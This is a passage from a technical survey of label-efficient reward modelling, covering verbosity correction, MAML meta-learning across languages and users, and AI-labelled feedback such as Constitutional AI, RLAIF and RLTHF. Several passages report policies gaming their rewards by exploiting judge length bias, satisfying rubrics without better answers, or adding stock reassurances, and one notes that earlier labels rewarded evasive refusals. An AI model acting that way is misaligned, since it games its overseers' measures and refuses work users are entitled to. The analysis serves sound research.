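Naming a spurious feature makes it possible to remove it. Most of ArmoRM's attributes were strongly correlated with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. The researchers corrected each attribute with

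adjusted attribute = attribute − λ · predicted verbosity,

choosing λ so that the adjusted attribute no longer correlated with verbosity across a reference dataset.

The improvement here comes from the subtraction. Collecting verbosity ratings would have changed nothing without it, because a linear layer fitted to frozen features by least squares has the same weights for helpfulness whether or not it also predicts verbosity. The correction also works only on average. It can leave a bias towards length on one kind of prompt and a bias against it on another, and it penalises detail even where readers want it. The problem is smaller in HelpSteer2 because the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness rating is only 0.08 there.

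Ratings can also overlap so much that they add little. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94. Helpful answers may nearly always be correct, or annotators who like a response may rate it highly on everything. In the second case, the attribute ratings repeat the overall judgement instead of explaining it.

### Attributes people cannot name

The HelpSteer2 annotators agreed less about coherence (0.43) and complexity (0.43) than about overall helpfulness (0.79), even though breaking a judgement into attributes is supposed to make it easier. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers removed responses on which annotators disagreed about helpfulness, and nearly all the responses were coherent, which left little variation for annotators to agree about. Still, naming an attribute evidently doesn't guarantee that people understand it the same way.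 Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues expect a similar problem with robots, where a person may want to teach comfort but not know how to demonstrate it.

PReF offers some evidence that people's choices can reveal preferences that their written descriptions miss. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how an assistant should behave towards them. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 62% of the time, while PReF's responses won 77% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after ten. A language model playing the participants made all these judgements, so the result needs confirming with real people. But it suggests that unnamed base functions are a better choice than a fixed list of attributes when taste is hard to put into words. However, it is hard to check whether an unnamed function is really measuring response length.

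### Features that large models already have

If a large model has already learned the features people care about, teaching it those features again may be unnecessary. LoRe's baselines partly support this. The existing reward model predicted the summary annotators' choices 57% of the time. Fitting a new final layer to its frozen features raised this to 60% with 2,000 comparisons and 64% with 3,000. The features therefore contained information about these annotators that the original score didn't reflect.

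The same result casts doubt on the 400-fold saving. With 4,096 features and 2,000 comparisons, the 4d/n formula gives a typical error of nearly 3, which is larger than most score gaps and implies that the new layer should have learned almost nothing. Since it did learn, the useful information must lie along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so a good embedding already provides some of the reduction in dimensions expected from using attributes.

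Both LoRe and ArmoRM, however, took their frozen features from reward models already trained on many comparisons. The same information may be harder to extract from a plain language model. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how preferences form inside a 32-layer Skywork reward model. On average, the gap between two responses' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM it reached that point earlier, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The Skywork result could mean that training on comparisons mostly changes the last few layers, or only that the final layer can't be used to read the earlier ones.

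Teaching features makes most sense when many different rewards have to share them, as in personalisation. It is less clearly worthwhile for a developer who wants one reward model for everyone and can start from a released one. A developer could test this by paying one group of annotators to rate attributes and another group the same amount to make comparisons, then training the same frozen model on each set. SIRL ran roughly that test for robots, and teaching features first did better only when there were enough answers to learn the features well.

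## Learning to adapt: meta-learning across languages and users

In meta-learning, developers train a reward model on many tasks so that it can quickly learn a new one from a few examples. This prepares the whole model, not only its features as supervised representation learning does. In preference learning, a task can be one goal for a robot, one language or one person's taste. A developer with plenty of comparisons for some tasks might need only ten or a hundred for a new one.

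### The inner and outer steps

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. It looks for a starting point from which one or a few training steps give a good model for any task in a family. In the inner step, the algorithm copies the current starting point w and adapts the copy to task i, using some of that task's examples:

w_i = w − α · ∇L_i(w).

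Here L_i is the loss on task i, ∇L_i is its gradient and α is the step size. In the outer step, the algorithm measures each adapted copy's loss on other examples from the same task, then moves the starting point to reduce the total:

w ← w − β · ∇ Σ L_i(w_i).

Joint training minimises Σ L_i(w) instead, which is the total loss before any adaptation. Preference model pretraining is joint training in this sense.

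A model with a single parameter w can show the difference. Suppose the loss on each task is (a/2)(w − c)², where c is the best setting and a controls how steeply the loss rises around it. Task 1 has a = 1 and c = 0, task 2 has a = 4 and c = 1, and the step size α is 0.2. Joint training solves w + 4(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.8, close to the optimum of the steeper task.

But the steep task needs the least help. One training step removes a fraction αa of the error, which is 80% on task 2 and only 20% on task 1. MAML takes this into account by minimising

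½ · (0.8w)² + 2 · (0.2(w − 1))²,

and arrives at w = 0.2, close to the slow learner's optimum.

| Training | Start | Total loss at start | Task 1 after one step | Task 2 after one step | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.208 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.064 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The last row shows first-order MAML, a common shortcut. Calculating the exact outer gradient takes a lot of computation for a large network because each adapted copy depends on the starting point through the inner step. First-order MAML ignores that dependence and applies the gradient at the adapted copy directly to the starting point.

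MAML's starting point has more than three times the total loss of the joint one before adaptation, but less than a third of it after one step. This advantage would disappear if both tasks were equally steep, because all three methods would then start at 0.5. The starting point also stops mattering when there is enough clean data to take many steps, since after ten steps the total loss is below 0.004 from any of the three.

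### Robots with new goals

Robotics researchers first used meta-learning to reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used MAML to pretrain a reward model on ten simulated tasks, then adapted it to six new ones, such as closing a window. Their method solved almost all the tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch and had needed up to 50,000.

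The simulator supplied those labels from the true reward. When people gave the labels instead, they often could not tell the two movements apart, so the researchers let them skip pairs. Pretraining also hindered one task, closing a door. A robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, but the pretrained reward model rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the old ones. They did not compare MAML with ordinary joint pretraining on the same ten tasks, so the twentyfold saving combines the effects of prior data and MAML.

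*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, by Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), presents a method that adapts to a new task from ten comparisons, even when each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. In earlier training, the method learns a code for each possible goal and a network that uses the code to predict which of two movements someone with that goal would prefer. For a new goal, it draws a pool of candidate codes and keeps the one whose predictions best match the answers, without taking any gradient steps on the new task. A human participant later gave 200 answers over 20 runs on each of three tasks, with an average error rate of 6.2%.

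Ten answers with a 20% error rate carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to pick one option out of about seven. That is enough for a simulated robot to learn whether to run forwards or backwards. It would not be enough to specify an unfamiliar set of values, so nearly everything has to come from the earlier training.

### Languages as tasks

In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) treat each language as a task. They test two methods that use first-order MAML. MAML-RLHF meta-trains the reward model, adapts it to the target language and then uses the adapted model to train a policy. MAML-DPO meta-trains the policy itself with the DPO loss.

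In most of the experiments, the researchers meta-trained on four of five Romance languages (French, Italian, Spanish, Catalan and Romanian). They then adapted the model with 100 comparisons in the fifth language or in an unrelated one. The policies were Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion. One baseline used only the 100 target-language comparisons. The other, called multitask, used the same multilingual data as MAML but set the inner step size to zero, which turns MAML into joint training. It was then adapted in the same way.

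The table gives each model's win rate, in per cent, against the original model before any of this training. Each cell lists the results for training on the target language alone, multitask training and MAML, in that order.

| Target | DPO, 270M | RLHF, 270M | DPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 53.8 / 66.3 / 66.9 | 49.1 / 64.6 / 66.2 | 52.1 / 58.5 / 59.9 |
| Catalan | 63.5 / 69.8 / 70.6 | 50.0 / 63.0 / 63.3 | 50.4 / 53.6 / 55.9 |
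| Romanian | 51.6 / 59.5 / 79.8 | 60.3 / 63.4 / 85.2 | 57.3 / 58.2 / 62.8 |
| Arabic | 53.7 / 61.1 / 75.4 | 50.7 / 59.3 / 76.9 | – |
| Slovak | 64.0 / 70.0 / 79.7 | 76.2 / 75.6 / 77.3 | – |
| Indonesian | 49.0 / 63.6 / 76.9 | 48.7 / 44.2 / 82.1 | – |
| Malayalam | 54.0 / 57.3 / 65.0 | – | – |
| Kannada | 59.3 / 57.4 / 78.4 | – | – |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 33.4%" is the 33.4-point gap between MAML-RLHF and plain RLHF in Indonesian. For the small model, MAML's median gain is about 18 points over target-only training and about 11 over multitask training. In French and Catalan, multitask training does nearly as well as MAML. For the 7-billion-parameter model, MAML gains 5 to 8 points over target-only training and 1 to 5 over multitask training.

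The large gains at 270 million parameters are hard to interpret because the baseline was probably not trained well and the opponent was weak. In French, plain DPO won 53.8% of the time with 100 comparisons, 56.2% with 4,000 and 54.0% with 40,000, so it learned almost nothing from 400 times more data. Taken literally, these results mean that meta-training plus 100 comparisons beats 40,000 comparisons without it, a saving of over 400 times. In the paper's sample, the opponent, the original Gemma model, answers a Romanian question in English, so a model could win often just by replying in the right language. MAML-DPO's answer is mostly in Romanian, with malformed phrases.

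BLOOM's learning curve looks more reasonable and gives a more believable estimate of how many labels MAML-DPO replaces. With plain DPO on target-language data alone, its French win rate rose from 52.1% with 100 comparisons to 64.9% with 8,000. If win rates rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, plain DPO would need about 1,400 comparisons to match MAML-DPO's 59.9%. The same calculation gives about 1,400 for Catalan and about 20,000 for Romanian, because plain DPO improved so slowly in Romanian.

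These comparisons come from *Okapi*, by Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who used ChatGPT instead of human annotators. ChatGPT translated four responses at a time into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Translation can turn a clumsy Romanian sentence into a smooth English one, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well a response reads in Romanian. Lin and colleagues' judge was a reward model trained on the same dataset, so their win rates measure agreement with ChatGPT's rankings.

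One judge reading English translations supplied the preferences, which makes the tasks more alike than real preferences might be. In one test, Lin and colleagues adapted BLOOM to French after meta-training on one of three sets of languages: Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; or Chinese and three Indian languages. The results overlapped within their standard errors, and they conclude that linguistic distance hardly matters. That is plausible for a general sense of what makes a good answer, which is most of what such a judge could provide. Whether tastes that differ between Romanian and Hindi speakers transfer as easily is still untested.

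### What the convergence theorem covers

Lin and colleagues also prove that MAML finds approximately the right starting point. The theorem for reward models assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that every task's comparisons cover every direction in feature space, and that the tasks' gradients differ by a limited amount σ. The inner step size α must also be small. Then, after enough iterations,

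expected distance from the best starting point ≤ 2ασ / m,

where m measures how sharply the meta-learning loss curves around its minimum. The theorem for DPO also requires that the reference model never favour one response in a pair over the other by more than a fixed factor.

Neither theorem covers a neural network whose features change during training. The tasks should also be independent draws from one distribution, which isn't obviously true of four Romance languages followed by Arabic.

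A second result compares the number of training steps needed to adapt. With either MAML or multitask training, starting from multilingual data takes fewer steps than starting from the target language alone if the languages' best settings are close together. MAML has a further advantage over multitask training only if its correction moves the start towards the plain average of the tasks' best settings. Lin and colleagues expect that it usually will, but they don't prove it.

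They judge a start by its average squared distance from those settings. In the worked example, the joint start and the full MAML start tie at 0.34, even though full MAML's loss after one step is less than a third of the joint start's. First-order MAML, the version they use, does better, at 0.25. These results depend partly on the step size of 0.2, which is large enough for full MAML to overshoot the average.

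The main limitation for label efficiency is that the analysis assumes unlimited data in the new language. The researchers note that with a finite number of comparisons, sampling error sets the same floor for MAML and plain DPO. The theorem therefore proves a saving in training steps, not in labels. A better starting point may also save labels, because training can stop before the model overfits if the model has less far to move, but the evidence for this is experimental.

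### Users as tasks

Meta-learning can also treat each user as a task. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which combines MAML with basis rewards. The inner step adjusts only the user's weights on the shared basis rewards. The outer step adjusts both the starting weights and the basis rewards so that this adaptation works well for as many users as possible. The researchers used a single inner step and two basis rewards, computed from the features of a frozen Skywork reward model.

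During meta-training, the algorithm uses a tenth of each user's comparisons for the inner step and the rest for the outer step. If a user has 100 comparisons, the algorithm adapts to that user on 10 and tests the result on the other 90. For a new user, it can use all the comparisons for adaptation.

Ordinary MAML minimises the average loss, so it can do well while neglecting unusual users. Cai and colleagues multiply each user's loss in the outer step by

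σ((loss − τ) / 0.5),

where σ is the logistic function and τ is the median loss in the batch. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. The trouble is that a user can be hard to predict because of unusual tastes or because of careless answers, and the formula gives extra weight in both cases. Given how inconsistent Ghafouri and colleagues found some annotators to be, part of the added emphasis may go to noise.

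The researchers tested the method on PRISM, the international survey that Bose and colleagues used for LoRe, and on human judgements of Reddit summaries. The PRISM data covered 1,287 users with about six conversations each. The summary data had only 40 annotators but thousands of comparisons from each. Half the people in each dataset were treated as new users. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices. All methods used the same Skywork features.

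| Dataset | Data from each new user | Single reward | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 comparisons | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Meta Reward Modeling did best each time, but it beat a single reward shared by all users by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. The paper reports relative improvements of around 1.5% over the best baseline, but those figures come from a version built on a newer Skywork model, while most of the baselines used the older one. That version scored 65.2%, 69.6% and 69.8%.

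In the PRISM row, LoRe is one point behind a single reward, whereas Bose and colleagues reported a ten-point lead on the same dataset. This supports the suspicion that the single reward in their experiment was poorly fitted.

Removing meta-learning from Cai and colleagues' method lowered its accuracy on new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, the largest drop from removing any component. But the single reward reached 64.2%, so most of the 1.8-point gain from meta-learning only made up for the harm done by fitting each user's weights separately with so little data. The test also leaves out an obvious control: training one set of weights on all users, then taking the same single step for each new user. Without that control, the 1.8 points could come from having any sensible shared starting point.

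Removing the extra weight on hard users lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average and by 0.7 points for the tenth of new users with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy for that group was 37.9% with the full method, worse than guessing, but chance could account for much of this low figure. If true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. To find users who are really hard to predict, one would select them using one set of comparisons and measure accuracy on another.

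Cai and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models, so it is unknown whether a gain of about a point would be noticeable in the responses. They also assume that a person's preferences stay fixed.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A model can also adapt to a user without an inner gradient step. Its developers train it on many users, each time giving it some of one user's comparisons and training it to predict another. The model can then adapt to a new user by reading their examples. The network's weights stay the same for everyone, so nothing needs to be fitted for each person and only their examples need to be stored. These examples take up space in every input, and a long history may not fit.

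Group Preference Optimization, which Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced for adapting to groups of people, trains a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the outcome of the next comparison from numerical representations of earlier ones. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it correctly predicted new users' choices 64.2% of the time on PRISM and 68.0% or 68.6% of the time on summaries, which is 0 to 0.4 percentage points better than the single reward model.

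*FSPO* (2025), from researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, applies meta-learning to a language model that writes the responses. The model infers what a user wants from a few labelled comparisons and answers accordingly. Real comparisons from enough different people are scarce, so the researchers generated over a million synthetic ones with public language models. They found that the data had to be diverse and each synthetic user's choices had to be consistent. The model won 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% with real people.

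The drop from 87% to 70% gives a rough idea of how much simulation misses, although the two tests may differ in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that synthetic comparisons cost one cent each, so a million would cost about $10,000. A million human comparisons at $1.30 each would cost $1.3 million. This form of meta-learning therefore depends on cheap AI labels for its training data.

### Comparison with joint pretraining

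Lin and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence on whether meta-learning beats plain pretraining followed by fine-tuning, because both methods used the same data. On the 7-billion-parameter model with 100 target-language comparisons, multitask pretraining added 3.5 points on average over target-only training, and MAML added another 2.8. So a little over half of the total gain came from adding comparisons in other languages rather than from meta-learning.

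MAML still led in all three languages with 8,000 comparisons in the target language, but with 40,000 the multitask model won in all three, by 2 to 3 points. The worked example predicts that MAML's lead will shrink as adaptation continues, but it doesn't predict a loss. Perhaps a starting point chosen for fast early progress is slightly worse for long training. At 270 million parameters, MAML-DPO kept its lead even with 40,000 comparisons, although the weak baselines make that result less convincing.

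Meta-learning therefore looks most useful when a new task resembles the earlier ones and comes with tens or hundreds of comparisons, and when the model learns the earlier tasks at different speeds. It probably also helps weaker models more. MAML's gains were much smaller on BLOOM than on Gemma, though the models come from different families and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The count of 100 comparisons excludes most of the labels used. Lin and colleagues describe the meta-training set for DPO as 12,000 comparisons per language in one place and 12,000 in total in another, so the total is between 12,000 and 48,000. They also used validation comparisons to decide when to stop adapting BLOOM. Meta Reward Modeling used 2,000 or 3,000 human comparisons from 20 annotators before adapting to the first new summary annotator.

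These labels are worth buying only if they can be reused for enough new tasks. In French and Catalan, meta-training reduced the comparisons BLOOM needed by about 1,300 per language. At that rate, a developer who had to pay for the meta-training data would recover the cost after 9 to 37 new languages. A developer who already has the data can try both MAML-DPO and multitask training with little compute, since each took 23 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, but would still need comparisons in the new language to tell which worked better.

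## Letting a language model do the labelling: AI feedback and mixed labelling

The million synthetic comparisons behind FSPO came from language models acting as annotators. In this approach, developers describe what they want, show a model two responses and record which one it picks. Training a reward model and a policy on these labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses, can label responses in place of a person because its training text contains many human judgements. Reviews, corrections and arguments all show what readers consider a good answer. The model can also apply written criteria, so a developer can change how it labels by rewriting them.

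The probabilities a language model assigns to text reflect some of this judgement, even when nobody asks the model for a label. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewarded small models for writing text to which a separate model assigned high probability. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its original version in 70% of comparisons when the second model was capable, and in 56% when the second model was randomly initialised. But a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way won only 44% of comparisons against a version trained with DPO, so preference labels still added some benefit.

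### From game rewards to a constitution

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to reward small agents for how they played games. Each prompt contained a description of the game, the user's goal, a record of what the agent had done, and a question about whether this met the goal. A short program turned GPT-3's yes or no answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

In one game, two agents negotiated over books, hats and balls, and the user wanted one of them to bargain in a particular style, such as being stubborn. Given three example negotiations with short explanations, GPT-3 labelled 90% of new ones correctly. A conventional classifier trained on the same three examples got 50% right and needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels showed the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

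GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the explanations. In another game, where a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, GPT-3 stayed accurate with a single explained example, but its accuracy dropped by 32% on average without the explanation. The classifier couldn't use explanations, so the experiment partly measures the value of explaining a choice. Ten people also rated agents trained on their own examples, giving them 3.7 out of 5 for matching the chosen style. The comparison agent scored 1.6, but it was easy to beat because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels.

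A few months earlier, Anthropic had used AI labels to train a full assistant. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers according to randomly chosen principles and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, and a feedback model chose between them, again using a random principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

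The researchers kept 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, which still made up 43% of the reward model's training data. Crowdworkers had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

In tests with crowdworkers, the new assistant was less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, at a given level of helpfulness. However, the test favoured the new assistant because the old labels taught a different goal from the one being tested. The workers who supplied those labels had marked which response was more harmful, which rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections.

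This weakness in the experiment is also a good argument for the method. Anthropic had collected about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons for its earlier assistant. Replacing them after a change of policy would cost about $57,000 at $1.30 each, while rewriting 16 principles costs almost nothing.

The method didn't prevent over-optimisation. After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

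### One label, step by step

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 to label preferences. For example, to compare two summaries of a Reddit post, they began the prompt with instructions that defined a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then gave the post, the two summaries, and a request to explain which was better. They added PaLM 2's explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=".

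At this point the model could continue with "1" or "2". The researchers take the probability of each and rescale the two so that they sum to one. For example, "1", which stands for summary A, might get 0.71.

The order of the summaries may have influenced that number, so the researchers repeat the procedure with B first. Suppose the model now gives "1" a probability of 0.59. Since "1" stands for B this time, A gets 0.41. The average for A is (0.71 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.56, so the label is 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. This is called a soft label because it records a degree of preference instead of a winner.

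The reward model trains on a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that accepts soft labels:

loss = −0.56 · log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) − 0.44 · log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)).

The loss is lowest when A's score is 0.24 above B's. A hard label for A would keep widening the gap between the scores, even though the model only slightly preferred A.

Swapping the order within each pair matters a lot for small models. The largest PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, while the smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the two labels stops the reward model from learning a position bias from these pairs, but many of them get labels near 50:50, which carry little information about quality.

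Asking the labelling model for an explanation can make soft labels less useful. Bai and colleagues found that the explanation usually committed the model to one response, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results than limiting them to between 20% and 80%. Without explanations, the model's original probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and worked much better than hard labels.

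Elaborate prompts didn't reliably help either. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, explanations raised the model's agreement with people from 77.4% to 78.0%, but adding eight worked examples without explanations lowered it to 69.8%.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues then trained some policies on AI labels and others on human labels for the same comparisons. Human evaluators compared the policies' summaries and helpful replies with those of the starting model. They separately judged whether replies to risky prompts were harmless. The starting model's replies to these prompts were harmless 64% of the time.

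| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies, win rate | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful replies, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless replies, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

AI and human labels worked about equally well on summaries and helpfulness. Using GPT-4's prices at the time, the researchers estimated that labelling a pair of summaries would cost 6 cents with AI and 67 cents with a human. They used equal numbers of AI and human labels, so the experiment doesn't show what a developer could gain by spending the same money on eleven times as many AI labels.

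The policies did equally well even though one reward model was more accurate. The reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human judgements of helpfulness 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. The first model may have scored higher partly because it learned the habits of its annotators, who also supplied the test labels. That would not help a policy judged by different people.

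The labelling errors may also be less serious than they look. PaLM 2 agreed with Anthropic's crowdworkers on 69% of helpfulness comparisons. By the earlier estimate, each of those workers was wrong about 25% of the time. If PaLM 2's errors were independent of theirs, that agreement rate would mean it was right about 88% of the time, more often than any one of them. The true figure is probably lower, since people and language models share some biases.

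The researchers also note that PaLM 2's 78% agreement on summaries compares well with the 73% to 77% agreement between people. The comparison favours the model, because its figure covers only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, while the figure for people includes close calls.

A much worse labeller still trained a good policy. The smallest PaLM 2, the same size as the policy, agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries. The policy trained on its labels won 68% of the time. After the length adjustment it won 59%, the same as the policy trained with the largest labeller. With 92,000 comparisons, even a noisy labeller can be good enough if it isn't consistently wrong in one direction.

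*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. More AI labels improve the estimate of the AI's probability but don't reduce the difference between it and the human probability. Developers need some human judgements to measure or correct that difference.

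### Sending some comparisons to people

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of summary labels, and the policy trained with it won 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixed schemes are designed to do better by choosing which comparisons people should judge.

According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Miranda and colleagues' hybrid preference routing (HyPER) predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses the predictions to decide which comparisons go to people. The human share therefore depends on the data. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and with best-of-N, but did not train policies on the mixtures with DPO or reinforcement learning.

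Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI labeller's mistakes instead. RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and it works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. A label that contradicts the general pattern ends up near the bottom, where mistakes are most common.
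3. People label a batch of pairs from the low end of the list.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels near the top of the list. The doubtful ones in between stay out.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset and then used the final reward model to label everything. People labelled about 9,700 of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons (6%) and about 6,500 of OpenAI's 93,000 summary comparisons (7%). Accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o to 89.6% with the reward model on Anthropic's data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries.

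They also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Anthropic's data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, corrected | 55.7% | 60.2% |

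These results overstate the saving, because nobody labelled anything for the experiment. The "human" answers were corrected labels from the existing datasets. To correct them, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels. Each of the 9,700 answers therefore drew on patterns in all 161,000 judgements. Corrected labels are also more consistent than people's own labels, so a reward model can learn them more easily. Real annotators would be least reliable on difficult pairs, which are the ones RLTHF sends them.

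The experiment doesn't show how much the targeting helped, either. With targeting but without repeating the human labels or filtering the AI ones, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% in five rounds. With all three, it reached 87.7%. The baseline with randomly chosen human labels appears to have used neither repetition nor filtering, so a fair test would add both to it.

The 6% figure also depends on how much of the data is counted. Within the quarter that RLTHF worked on, people labelled 24% of Anthropic's pairs and 28% of the summary pairs, while GPT-4o was wrong on about 25% and 21%. *ACT as Human* (2025), a paper on data annotation in general, treats the AI labeller's error rate as the ideal human share, since a perfect search would need only that many checks to find every mistake. Because real searches are imperfect, it recommends a buffer, and an extra 10% nearly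 closed the remaining performance gap in four of six datasets. By that standard, RLTHF's human share within the quarter was ordinary. The share fell further, to about 6% of the full data, because the reward model labelled the other three-quarters by itself.

A developer may also be able to buy more than one kind of human label. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to split a fixed budget between correct answers written by people and people's choices between AI-generated answers.

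### Rubrics, critiques and the human labels that remain

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces how AI feedback expanded from preference labels to model evaluation and then to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A judge model checks a response against each criterion, and the results become the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift from human judgements of individual answers to reusable judges that apply human criteria.

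People don't have to write the rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 health prompts with automatically written rubrics, then graded it on 500 others with rubrics written by experts. The model scored higher than one trained with an earlier kind of automatic rubric. The test did not include a model trained on the experts' own rubrics, so it doesn't show how much automating the rubrics lowered the score.

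Human comparisons can be used to check the rubrics. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes rubrics and another scores responses with them, and both are rewarded when the scores match existing human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trains its judge on the median verdict of several leading models, with no human input at this stage. Taking the median removes one model's odd verdicts but keeps any bias that most of the models share.

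A policy can also learn to satisfy a checklist without giving a better answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to prevent this by grouping 20 to 30 narrow criteria into two to five broader ones.

Technical papers from AI companies show that people still supply labels, mostly to train or check automatic judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of per cent of the total, and an automatic process then curated tens of millions more. At the team's stated pace, nine months of work would have produced at most about 120,000 annotations. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set gave almost no improvement, so the human judgements mattered mainly as a guide to which automatic labels to keep. POLAR also needed rankings by staff after its automatic pretraining.

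Alibaba's researchers have also used written human criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that explain their choice before making it. They counted an explanation as flawed if it differed too much from a human critic's, as measured by another model. When the judge picked the right response, its explanation was flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only two options, a judge can be right by luck or for a trivial reason. However, some of the explanations counted as flawed may have been valid but different from the human's.

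They give a judge extra reward when its main points match the human critic's. Because a critique takes longer to write than a choice takes to make, they train a second model to predict this extra reward for comparisons that have only a preference label. *EnGRICH* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of data, with 12,000 comparisons that include human critiques and 48,000 that don't. Like the explanations in Kwon and colleagues' games, a critique explains why one response is better.

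### Length and the judge's own style

AI judges have biases, and a policy trained on their labels can exploit them. The most familiar is a preference for longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Training on AI labels raised the average to 164, and training on human labels raised it to 161. Adjusting for length lowered both win rates by 12 points. On this task at least, using human labels instead would not have removed the bias.

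Judges may also favour text like their own, and the evidence is strongest when they rate their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to style or to the kind of evidence cited.

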